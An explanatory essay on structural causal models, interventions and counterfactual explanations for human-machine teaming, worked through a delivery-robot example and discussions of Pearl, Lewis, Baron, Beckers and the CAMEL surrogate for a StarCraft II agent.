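# Causal models and counterfactual explanations for mutual understanding between humans and machines

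## What a human teammate needs to know about a machine

People who work with a machine often want to know why it made a particular decision. One kind of explanation gives the causes of the decision. A closely related kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Computer scientists and engineers have many ways to produce both kinds. Whether an explanation is true of the machine is a separate question, and so is whether it helps the person work better.

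Suppose a wheeled robot carries medical supplies from a depot to a clinic across a river. It can take a nearly direct route over a short bridge or a long road that crosses upstream. One wet morning, it takes the long road. Its human teammate, who is waiting at the clinic and drove over the bridge the evening before, asks it why.

Suppose a robot takes a long road instead of crossing a bridge, and its human teammate asks why. A printout of every sensor reading since dawn would be accurate but would help her very little. "The long road was the best route" would add nothing, since she can assume that the robot's software rated it best. It would be much better to tell her that the robot's camera system had classified the bridge as flooded, and that the robot would have crossed if the bridge had been dry. She could act on that, provided it is true. But the software might have avoided a dry bridge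 too, because of the weight of the load or because an old map marks the bridge as closed, and the flood might merely be the most plausible reason to give.

### Learned models, policies and black boxes

Older automatic systems follow instructions that a programmer wrote. Much of the software in today's robots comes instead from machine learning, in which a program adjusts many numbers until its outputs fit examples or its behaviour earns a high score in practice. The result is a learned model, in effect a very long formula that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "flooded".

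An agent is any system that acts towards a goal, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The robot's policy takes in the robot's position, load, map and the output of the camera system, and returns the next move. An engineer can write a policy by hand or use a learning program to produce one.

Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe what goes in and what comes out but can't follow what happens between. A learned model is usually hard to follow even for its makers, who can print every number in it, but there may be billions of them and none is labeled with a concept such as "flood". Earlier systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, could explain a conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research on teams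 of people and AI, says such printouts improved users' trust and insight, though they were often a poor match for what people want from an explanation. The review says explaining a deep-learning system is more like explaining how to ride a bicycle.

A language model learns from text to compute which words are likely to follow the words so far, and it writes whole answers by repeating that step. Chatbots run on language models, and a robot can use one to plan a route or to talk about it. A language model writes a sentence about its own decision by the same process as any other sentence, so the sentence's fluency is not evidence that it is correct.

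### The model in the teammate's head

The teammate also has a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that she uses to predict it. She might expect the robot to take the shortest open route, and she asks about the detour because it doesn't fit that picture. If her picture includes causes, such as water on the bridge making the robot turn away, she can also work out what the robot would do in situations neither of them has met yet.

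People already know much of this about human colleagues. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* that knowing a teammate is human tells people roughly how much he can remember and how fast he works, among other things. Software agents vary far more. People also predict what colleagues will do by asking what they themselves would do, but Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, consider this unreliable when the colleague is a machine. The National Academies also expect accurate mental models to become harder to maintain, because systems that keep learning change what they can do and how they do it.

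Psychologists who study human teams use the term "shared mental models" for the understanding of the task and of one another that team members have in common. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) gives the example of medical trauma teams, whose shared expectations about roles and protocols let specialists coordinate quickly and still adapt when a case isn't routine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) extends the idea to teams that include an AI system. In these teams, the shared model has to cover how the system works, what the human is good at, and who does what.

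Sharing everything would be a mistake, however. Teams also depend on transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what, which lets each member leave some matters to the others. Harbers and colleagues note that a team whose members all know the same things tends towards groupthink. They also note that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far two mental models overlap, which makes the promising results on shared models and team performance harder to interpret. The clinic worker needs to know the parts of the robot's workings that bear on her own decisions, but not details such as wheel torque.

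### Four uses of an explanation

What a human teammate needs to know about a robot depends on what she means to do with the answer. She may want to predict which way it will go if it rains again tomorrow, or if the load is half as heavy. Klein and colleagues treat mutual prediction as a basic requirement of joint work, since people can plan their own share of an interdependent job only when they can foresee what the others will do. Their example of failure is the airliner, where pilots have often wondered what the flight-management computer was doing, why, and what it would do next. A rule of thumb such as "it avoids the bridge after rain" would help her a lot with prediction, even without the reason.

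The rule of thumb isn't enough for her to rely on the robot only when it is right, because it doesn't tell her whether the bridge really is impassable after rain. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, a user can accept the model's verdict on the kinds of case where it does well and ignore it on the rest, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

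If the robot is wrong, its human teammate may want to correct it, so she needs to know which part failed. The robot would take the same detour whether its camera system mistook wet planks for floodwater or its map wrongly marked the bridge as closed. Both faults might even lead her to predict the same behavior on the next wet day. But the first requires retraining the camera system and the second requires editing the map. If an explanation identifies the wrong fault, she will try to repair a part that works.

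Her last possible purpose is to coordinate with the robot, and for that the reason may matter less than the timing. She has to know that the supplies will be late before she sends the unloading crew home. A 2018 crash, in which a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian, shows what can happen when a machine does not share information with its operator. *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu et al., 2021) reports that the car's system registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact. It selected the brakes 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in delay postponed braking by one second. The human operator saw the pedestrian one second before impact and braked one second after it. The book calls the car a poor team player because it did not pass on information that its operator needed.

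That operator needed an alert and could not have used a full explanation. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which shows what the system is doing now, from explainability, which gives the reasoning behind an action, usually afterwards. When time is short, their committee expects people to decide from the display, and expects explanations mainly to improve the mental model people use next time.

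### Trust and justified trust

Many designers offer explanations to increase trust, which is a doubtful aim by itself. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust an automatic system without relying on it, for example when she has no time to switch it on.

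People can also trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add that trust should attach to particular functions rather than to the machine as a whole. The clinic worker might reasonably trust the robot's steering but doubt its ability to detect floodwater.

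A person's trust can match a robot's reliability by accident. Suppose she trusts the robot because its control screen looks professional, and the robot happens to be reliable. This causes no trouble until a sensor starts to fail. The screen still looks professional, so she trusts the robot as much as before. Jacovi and Miller therefore count trust as warranted only if it is caused by the machine's ability to do what the person relies on it to do. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust a machine, making it better or worse, either secretly or openly, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust moves with the change, the more of it was warranted.

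Usage varies. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses "warranted" for the causal link and "justified" for trust when the person's behaviour suits the machine's trustworthiness. The useful definition for judging explanations combines parts of both. Justified trust is trust that fits what the machine can do under the conditions at hand, guides reliance accordingly, and would change if the machine's abilities changed. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it lowers someone's trust in a bad flood detector.

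Such trust can come from judging either reasoning or results. Jacovi and Miller compare a doctor who cites respectable studies with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. To judge the reasoning, the patient must understand what it really was and have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. Judging results requires that the past cases resemble the coming one, so a hundred deliveries in dry weather are little evidence of how a machine will perform in a flood.

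### Understanding in both directions

The robot's best reply to the clinic worker also depends on what she believes and wants. She crossed the bridge last evening and believes it is still passable. If the robot's software estimates her beliefs, it can identify the one fact she lacks, which is that the river rose overnight. This morning she might want the insulin within the hour but not mind when the bandages arrive. If the software also has a record of these preferences, it can propose sending the insulin another way.

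Mutual understanding between a person and a machine means that the person can predict the machine and the machine can represent what the person believes and wants. Here, "represent" means that the software stores an estimate of these things and that the estimate affects what the machine does; the term makes no claim about consciousness.

Klein and colleagues require a machine to be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict others. They once watched an army exercise in which a brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure he had noticed a change on the shared display. The commander couldn't tell whether the officer had seen it, and the system gave him no way to check. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe the exchange between people and machines as two-way explanation, in which people convey their intentions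 to the machine and the machine explains its actions to them. It was still unsettled in 2022 how much the machine's explanations add to a team's performance, and the National Academies listed this as a research need.

### Deignan's argument for causal models

In 2020 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held two symposia where AI researchers and systems engineers discussed teams of people and autonomous machines. The book that Lawless and colleagues edited grew out of these symposia. One chapter makes an unusually direct argument that these teams need causal models.

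In *Human–Machine Understanding*, Paul Deignan (2021), a research engineer at Lockheed Martin, starts from the remark that trust is a human condition. He concludes that a person's trust in a machine can rest on counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a given case had something been different. The chapter makes this argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, and with "trust" read as justified trust, it has five premises.

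1. Justified trust in a machine requires that the person can predict its actions across the conditions in which she will use it. Deignan calls this range the domain of trust, and wants it as wide as possible so that the team can work in the widest range of situations. For the robot it would include floods, heavy loads and failing sensors as well as ordinary mornings.

2. Prediction across all those conditions requires answers to what-if questions. Watching the robot shows what it does in the situations that happen to arise. The teammate also has to know what it would do in situations that have not arisen, above all those with a great deal at stake, which in Deignan's words "make or break the bonds of trust".

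3. Those answers come from a causal model. The kind that Deignan has in mind is a structural causal model: a set of variables with one equation for each, saying how its value is produced from its causes and from background factors. With such a model of the robot, someone can change "bridge flooded" to "bridge dry", leave the rest of the morning as it was, and calculate the route.

4. Engineers can build such a model for the machine, in terms that the person can grasp. Deignan's ground for this is that machines are deterministic, so that every action has a cause which a model can in principle describe. Most of the chapter sets out a procedure for building the model from the machine's recorded data.

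5. People who get these answers do predict the machine better, and rely on it more appropriately. Deignan leaves this premise unstated and reports no experiment with users, but the step from a good causal model to a person's justified trust depends on it.

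## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Deignan's argument relies on structural causal models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed them into a general theory of interventions and counterfactuals. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses them as the basis for a general account of how AI systems can explain their decisions.

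### The parts of a structural causal model

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a combination of four things:

- a set of background factors, whose values come from outside the model
- a set of explained variables (the technical term is "endogenous"), whose values come from other variables in the model
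- one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its direct causes, called its parents, and from background factors
- a probability for each combination of values that the background factors can take

For a variable V with parents PA and background factors U, the equation has the form V := f(PA, U).

A simplified version of the delivery robot, without the camera and the map, shows how the parts fit together. The robot picks its route from a single risk score and takes the long road when the score exceeds 1. The cargo weighs 50 kg dry, and rain adds 10 kg.

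- Weather: W := A, where W = 1 means rain and W = 0 means dry
- Load in kilograms: L := 50 + 10W
- Risk score: S := 0.02L + 0.5W + U
- Route: R := long road if S > 1, otherwise bridge

The two background factors are A and U. A is the state of the atmosphere, and U is everything else that affects the score, such as wind or a low battery.

The sign := gives each equation a direction. Algebraically, L = 50 + 10W can be rearranged as W = (L − 50)/10 to infer the weather from the weight. But rain makes the cargo heavy, not the reverse, and an ordinary equals sign can't express that direction. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, complains that only a few decades ago scientists had no equation for the obvious fact that "mud does not cause rain".

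The equations also define a graph, with an arrow to each variable from every variable that appears in its equation. The robot's graph has arrows from weather to load and score, from load to score, and from score to route. Rain adds 0.5 to the score directly and another 0.2 by making the cargo 10 kg heavier. The graph shows both paths but not how much each contributes. Because the graph has no loops, once the background factors have values, solving the equations in order gives exactly one value for every variable.

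Any such model depends on many conditions that it leaves out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The flame also needs oxygen, but the model omits it and assumes there is enough. The robot's equations likewise assume that both routes exist and that the motors work.

### Setting a variable and observing it

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside the model. This replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so the change in X can affect only variables downstream of X.

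Suppose the robot's human teammate wraps the cargo in a waterproof sheet of negligible weight, so that the cargo weighs 50 kg in any weather. This is the intervention do(L = 50), which replaces the equation L := 50 + 10W with L := 50. The weather no longer affects the load, though it still affects the score directly.

Seeing that the load is 50 kg is different, because without the sheet a light load is a sign of dry weather. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings and, whatever the weather, U is −0.1 on 80% of mornings and +0.1 on the other 20%. On wet mornings the score is 1.6 or 1.8, and the robot always takes the long road. On dry mornings the score is 0.9 or 1.1, and the robot takes the long road 20% of the time. Someone who reads "50 kg" on the loading bay's scale can conclude that the morning is dry and the chance of the long road is 20%.

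If the sheet is on every morning, the load is always 50 kg, but half of the mornings are still wet. The score on wet mornings is 1.4 or 1.6, so the robot takes the long road on all of them. It also takes the long road on 20% of dry mornings, which brings the total to 60% of all mornings. P(long road | do(L = 50)) is therefore 0.6, whereas P(long road | L = 50) is 0.2.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker example with two dice. An observer sees only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the observer decides to report the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6, because misreporting the sum doesn't change the dice.

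### Pearl's three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association covers what one observation indicates about another. For example, sales records are enough to show that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention covers what would happen if someone changed something, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Sales records alone don't answer this, since the shop may have raised its prices in the past for reasons that also affected demand. The counterfactual level covers what would have happened in a particular case if the past had been different. Pearl's example is what Joe, who had two years of college and earns a certain salary, would earn if he had finished.

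All three can be asked about the robot's load:

| Level | Question | Chance of the long road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | The scale reads 50 kg. Which way will the robot go? | 20% |
| Intervention | If we keep the cargo at 50 kg every morning, which way will it go? | 60% |
| Counterfactual | This morning it rained, the load was 60 kg and the score was 1.6. Which way would the robot have gone with a load of 50 kg? | 100% |

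The levels form a hierarchy because a model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer the other two kinds, but the reverse isn't true. Even a controlled experiment generally can't settle a counterfactual question, since a doctor who has treated a patient can't go back and observe the same patient untreated. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher one.

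Someone who asks a robot "Why did you take the long road?" is asking about one morning. An answer such as "I would have crossed if it had been dry" is a claim at the counterfactual level. Records of what the robot usually does on dry mornings can support that claim but cannot settle whether it is true.

### Computing what would have happened

The robot's log for the morning shows rain, a load of 60 kg and a score of 1.6. Given the complete model, we can compute whether the robot would have crossed the bridge in dry weather in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

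1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what happened. It rained, so A = 1. The score equation gives 1.6 = 0.02 × 60 + 0.5 × 1 + U, which is 1.6 = 1.7 + U, so U = −0.1.
2. Action: change the variable. Replace W := A with W := 0 and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Prediction: recompute, using the background factors from the first step. The load is now 50 + 10 × 0 = 50 kg. The score is 0.02 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. This is below 1, so the robot takes the bridge.

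So according to the model, the robot would have crossed this morning if it had been dry. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) uses the same subtraction to find a person's background factors. Each factor is the observed value of a variable minus the value its equation predicts from the variable's parents.

The remainder U matters because it keeps the particulars of the real morning the same in the imagined one. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) describes the background factors as the situation of an individual, which has to be the same in both. Suppose the log had shown a score of 1.8 instead, with the same weather, load and route. U would have been +0.1 and the dry score 1.1, so the robot would have taken the long road in any weather. The same explanation can therefore be true of one wet morning and false of another that looks identical to a person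 watching the robot.

If the robot had logged only the weather and the route, the first step would yield probabilities for U instead of a single value. These would match the original probabilities, since the robot takes the long road on every wet morning whatever the value of U. The best available answer would then be an 80% probability that the robot would have crossed.

The answer also depends on how the background factors enter the equations, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses. Suppose instead that U is the robot's extra sensitivity to rain, so that the score equation is S := 0.02L + (0.5 + U)W. On wet mornings this gives the same scores as the original equation. But on the morning with a score of 1.8, U = +0.1 would have had no effect in dry weather. The dry score would have been 1.0, and the robot would have crossed because the score didn't exceed 1.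 The original equation gives the long road for the same log. This is why *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) says the three steps require the modeller to know every function and the probabilities of the background factors.

### What to hold fixed

In the dry version of the morning, the load fell to 50 kg because dry weather keeps the cargo dry. An easy mistake is to change only the weather and keep every other recorded number. The table shows four versions of the morning, all with U = −0.1.

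| Version | Weather | Load | Score | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | rain | 60 kg | 1.6 | long road |
| Weather set to dry | dry | 50 kg | 0.9 | bridge |
| Load set to 50 kg | rain | 50 kg | 1.4 | long road |
| Weather set to dry, load set to 60 kg | dry | 60 kg | 1.1 | long road |

The last version describes a dry morning on which the cargo is still 10 kg heavier. This is the wrong calculation for "if it had been dry", and it reverses the answer, though it would be sensible if, for example, someone had soaked the boxes with a hose. In general, computing an interventional counterfactual means holding fixed the background factors and all the equations except the one being replaced, and letting everything downstream change.

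People don't always follow this rule when they imagine alternatives. The sentence "if the load had been 50 kg, the robot would have crossed" is false on the interventional reading, because the rain continues and the score is 1.4. But a listener might reason that an unwrapped load weighs 50 kg only in dry weather, so the morning would have been dry and the robot would have crossed. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps all the causal laws and traces the supposed change back to different earlier conditions.

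*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general mathematical treatment of backtracking within causal models. It uses a firing squad to illustrate the difference between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman hadn't shot? On the interventional reading, the first rifleman disobeys or his gun jams, the second still shoots, and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, riflemen always follow the signal, so there was no signal and no court order, and the prisoner lives.

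Backtracking usually needs a way to choose among the possibly many earlier conditions that would produce the supposed change. In a numerical example from the same paper, X is set outside the model, Y is X plus a background factor, and Z is X plus Y plus another background factor. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors of Y and Z are 1 and −1. Changing Y to 3 by intervention leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking from Y = 3 gives the same answer if the change in Y came from its own background factor. If the change came from X, then X = 2 and Z = 4. If it came equally from X and the background factor, Z = 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore assign each alternative set of background factors a probability given the actual set, usually a higher one for sets closer to what happened.

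The robot's load depends only on the weather, so there is no such choice about the weather here. But some suppositions have no backtracking answer. For example, the equations never produce a load of 55 kg, so no earlier conditions could have led to one. An intervention can still set the load to 55 kg, which gives a score of 1.5.

The backtracking reading suits diagnosis, where an engineer asks what would have to have been different for the score to be 0.9. For recourse, meaning actions a person can take to change a machine's decision, von Kügelgen and colleagues favour interventions. In their example, a loan applicant is told to raise her income by $5,000. Whether this gets her the loan depends partly on how the higher income affects her savings, which the lender also considers.

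Psychological experiments have found that people switch between backtracking and non-backtracking readings of counterfactuals. People backtrack more when asked explicitly about the causes of the imagined change, and most don't backtrack when asked directly about its effects. How reliably the causes involved produce their effects also influences which reading people use.

A robot's explanation should therefore make clear in which sense it uses a counterfactual. If the robot reports that it would have crossed with a 50 kg load, and means this in the backtracking sense, its teammate may order waterproof sheets and find that the supplies still arrive late. Saying "In the same rain, a lighter load would have made no difference" makes that mistake much less likely.

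### Lewis and the nearest possible worlds

Philosophers had worked on the meaning of counterfactuals well before computer scientists took them up. In David Lewis's influential account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. If no possible world has A, the statement is trivially true. The main difficulty is saying what makes one world closer than another.

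Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, discusses two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that each conclusion is right in some contexts, but he thinks people normally keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. He also notices that backtracking, which revises the past to fit the supposition, tends to come with the phrase "would have to have been". The phrase is therefore a useful clue to which reading a speaker intends.

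On this normal reading, the closest worlds match the actual one until shortly before A, depart from it through what Lewis calls a small miracle, and then follow the usual laws. An intervention in a causal model is similar, but it replaces an equation instead of introducing a miracle. Pearl argues that the two accounts are essentially equivalent, but the logic in Briggs's *Interventionist counterfactuals* differs from Lewis's in some cases. Suppose the gas grill's flame is on high. "If the flame had been low or medium, it would have been medium" might seem true if medium is closer to high. In Briggs's logic it is false, because it must hold under every intervention that the "if" clause allows, including setting the flame to low.

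Lewis wanted to derive the difference between past and future from the closeness of worlds, without stipulating it. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes. Causal models avoid this problem because the modeller supplies the direction of each equation. The accuracy of a counterfactual computed from a model therefore depends on those directions, and the modeller needs a reason from outside the model to believe them.

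### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Suppose an engineer has thousands of the robot's logs, all from mornings without waterproof sheets, and fits this equation to them:

S = 0.07L − 2.5 + U

It gives 1.0 + U for a 50 kg load and 1.7 + U for a 60 kg load. The true equation gives the same scores because, in these logs, a 60 kg load always comes with rain. No number of further logs of the same kind could distinguish the two equations.

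For a load wrapped in the waterproof sheet on a wet morning with U = −0.1, the fitted equation gives a score of 0.9, which means taking the bridge, while the true one gives 1.4, which means taking the long road. The fitted equation therefore gives the wrong answer to the intervention question about wrapping the cargo from now on, and also to the counterfactual question about what would have happened this morning with a lighter load. It does give the right backtracking answers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models always give the same backtracking answers if they produce the same values from the same background factors, so backtracking questions can't reveal which model has the causes right.

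Mistakes of this kind can be deadly in medicine. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. A program using these records would correctly predict a higher death rate among untreated patients. But the drug helps only people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people develop, so most patients who take it are people it helps. The survival rate would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

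The counterfactual answers differ even more from the raw comparison. Only about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. Someone who read the 74% survival rate as the chance that treatment would have saved these patients would be badly wrong, and might blame doctors who had chosen well.

Pearl argues that fitting the data more closely can't remove the problem, because the missing information isn't in the observations. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly says that standard machine-learning models can generally handle only observational questions. Learning programs that act and record the results are less limited. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards for its actions, at the level of intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts multi-armed bandits at the same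 level. These are programs that repeatedly choose among a few options and learn how much reward each one gives.

Even a predictor that uses the right causes can fail to answer a counterfactual question correctly if it returns only a probability. A perfect model of the robot's habits would give a 20% chance of the long road in dry weather, which is correct for dry mornings in general. For the morning with a score of 1.6, however, the chance is zero, and working that out requires the log, the score equation and the value of U.

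The engineer's two equations are easier to tell apart, because she can wrap the cargo on one wet morning and read the score. If it is 1.4 or 1.6, the fitted equation is wrong, since it allows only 0.9 or 1.1.

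## Whether the causal model describes the world, the machine or its behaviour

The robot's four equations describe two systems. The weather and load equations describe the world, where rain makes the cargo heavier whichever route the software picks, and the score and route equations describe the software. Working out what the robot would have done on a dry morning took all four. Someone testing the software alone would use only the score and route equations and get a different answer.

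On the wet morning with a 60 kg load and U = −0.1, the score was 1.6. If a faulty sensor had reported dry weather and nothing else had changed, the score would have been 0.02 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 1.1, and the robot would still have taken the long road. If the weather had actually been dry, that would also have made the cargo lighter, so the score would have been 0.9 and the robot would have taken the bridge.

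Both statements are true, but "It would have taken the long road even with a dry reading" describes the software alone, while "It would have crossed if it had been dry" describes the software together with the weather and the cargo. A mechanic who suspects the rain sensor needs the statement about the reading, because she can infer from it that a new sensor wouldn't have changed the route. The clinic worker, planning next week's deliveries, needs the one about the weather. "Rain was the reason" wouldn't give either of them the information they need.

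### Four things a causal model can describe

Researchers on explainable AI use the phrase "the causal model" for at least four things:

- A model of the environment describes how things outside the machine affect one another. It can answer "Why was the cargo so heavy?" It can't explain the choice of route unless someone adds a description of the robot.
- A model of the input-output function describes which output the machine computes for each input. It can answer "Which readings made the software choose the long road?"
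- A model of the internal computation describes the steps between input and output, and can answer "Which part of the software went wrong?"
- A surrogate model is a simpler model that engineers fit to a machine's recorded behaviour so that they can read explanations off it. It can answer "What does the robot usually do when the load is heavy?" It answers "Why did it do that?" only if the imitation still holds in the situation that the explanation asks people to imagine.

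Engineers can run a learned model on any input, but they usually lack a description of its input-output function short enough for a person to use.

### Baron on the machine, Beckers on the world

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, argues that counterfactual explanations can give people causal understanding of the machine itself, that is, true beliefs about which inputs caused the program to give one output rather than another.

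The argument relies on a definition of cause from the philosopher James Woodward. An input is a cause of the output if some possible change to it would change the output while all the other inputs stay fixed. In Baron's example, a program refuses Sara a loan but would have approved it if her income had been 4,000 higher, so her income is a cause of the refusal. When several inputs have to change together to change the output, Baron treats the group as one variable and calls each member part of a cause. Every correct counterfactual explanation names an input or group of inputs whose change would reverse the output, so it gives some true information about causes.

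The robot's software illustrates both cases. The robot crosses unless its score exceeds 1. Changing only the rain reading leaves the score at 1.1, so rain isn't a cause by itself. The load is a cause by itself if it could be much lighter, because at 30 kg the score would be 1.0 even in the rain. Rain is also part of a cause, because a dry reading together with a 50 kg load gives a score of 0.9.

The grouping rule needs tightening, however. Changing the load and the colour of the boxes together can also reverse the route, so colour would count as part of a cause although the software does not use it. Requiring every change in the group to be necessary would fix this. The dry reading and the 50 kg load meet this requirement, since neither reverses the route without the other.

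Baron concedes that the information may be incomplete. Most methods report only the smallest changes that reverse a decision, so they can miss an input that matters only when it changes a lot. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that the program used his race. A dishonest bank could measure the size of changes so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income. Race would then never appear in the explanation, however much it affected the decision. Baron proposes giving people a searchable database of all the causes and partial causes, along with a selection of changes they could realistically make. Compiling the database means testing a huge number of combinations of inputs, and Baron leaves open whether computers can do this in practice.

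In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) is interested in causes in the system that the machine represents. People often want an explanation so that they can act on it, and changing one thing in the world may change others. In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. A program trained on the bank's records might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. The counterfactual "with a box, the program would have predicted approval" would then be true of the program, but renting a box would bring an applicant no closer to getting a loan.

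Even an explanation that gets the causes right can mislead people about what to do. In the same example, savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 therefore has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, and she then spends 20,000 of her savings, her total falls to 150,000 and the bank turns her down. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to state which variables, here her savings, must be left alone for it to hold.

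Many methods for advising people avoid the problem by assuming that no input affects any other. In the robot example, this means leaving the cargo at 60 kg on a dry morning. Beckers notes that the assumption is rarely true, and proves that it makes several kinds of causal explanation indistinguishable.

Baron and Beckers don't contradict each other, and Baron says explicitly that their projects have different subjects. But the projects need very different evidence. Anyone who can run the program can check Baron's claims about it. Beckers's explanations require a causal model of the world, and Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of one while acknowledging that such models are hard to obtain. Beckers's objection also applies to Baron's second list, since a rise in Sara's income may change her savings too. Explanations of a machine can still suggest what to investigate in the world, and *The role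 of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes work that uses them to identify experiments worth doing.

### CAMEL, a surrogate for a game-playing agent

CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) is a prominent attempt to explain an acting agent with a surrogate. The research company Charles River Analytics led the project, with Brown University among its partners, under a four-year contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL* puts the contract's value at close to $8 million.

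The main test used the strategy game StarCraft II. A person defends a base with two groups of five marines and can hand control of one group to an AI agent. Afterwards, the person can replay the game and ask why the agent acted as it did. In an example from Charles River Analytics, a user asks why the agent attacked and learns that it would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher.

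In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues explain why they built a separate model of an agent's behaviour. Suppose a vision system fails to detect a pedestrian. A person might want to know whether brighter clothing would have helped, but the system's inputs are pixels, and none of them represents clothing. Changing the pixels can lead to false conclusions about clothes. The team therefore chose variables that people already use and fitted a model that links them to the agent's actions.

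XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, which documents the software, calls these "derived variables" because a program computes them from the raw game data. One is the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. The surrogate gives the joint probability of these variables and the agent's actions. To explain an action, the surrogate searches for changes to the variables that would lead it to predict a different action. One resulting explanation is that the agent would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. The team fitted the surrogate to several hundred games, and it was over 99% accurate on held-out data.

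That is good evidence that the surrogate predicts the agent's actions in games like the recorded ones, but much weaker evidence for the sentence about location A3. Suppose the marines' health is low whenever more than two enemies gather in the top half, and the agent responds only to health. A surrogate that used the number of enemies instead would predict the agent perfectly in these games, but the sentence would be false. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, as with the engineer's fitted equation for the robot. Searching for counterfactuals increases the risk of error, because it queries the surrogate on combinations of values that may be rare or absent in the data.

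*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats explanations based on such patterns as, at best, hints for forming hypotheses. A stronger claim needs evidence of what happens when someone changes a variable. For the sentence about location A3, that would mean adding enemies to a saved game and letting the agent play on.

A derived variable can group together many different game positions, such as all those with three enemies in the top half. The agent might move to A3 if the third enemy is near the base but not if it is in a far corner. In that case, the number of enemies in the top half would not be enough to determine what the agent would do. A good variable for explanation therefore has to be one that people understand, and the machine has to respond in much the same way to all the situations the variable covers.

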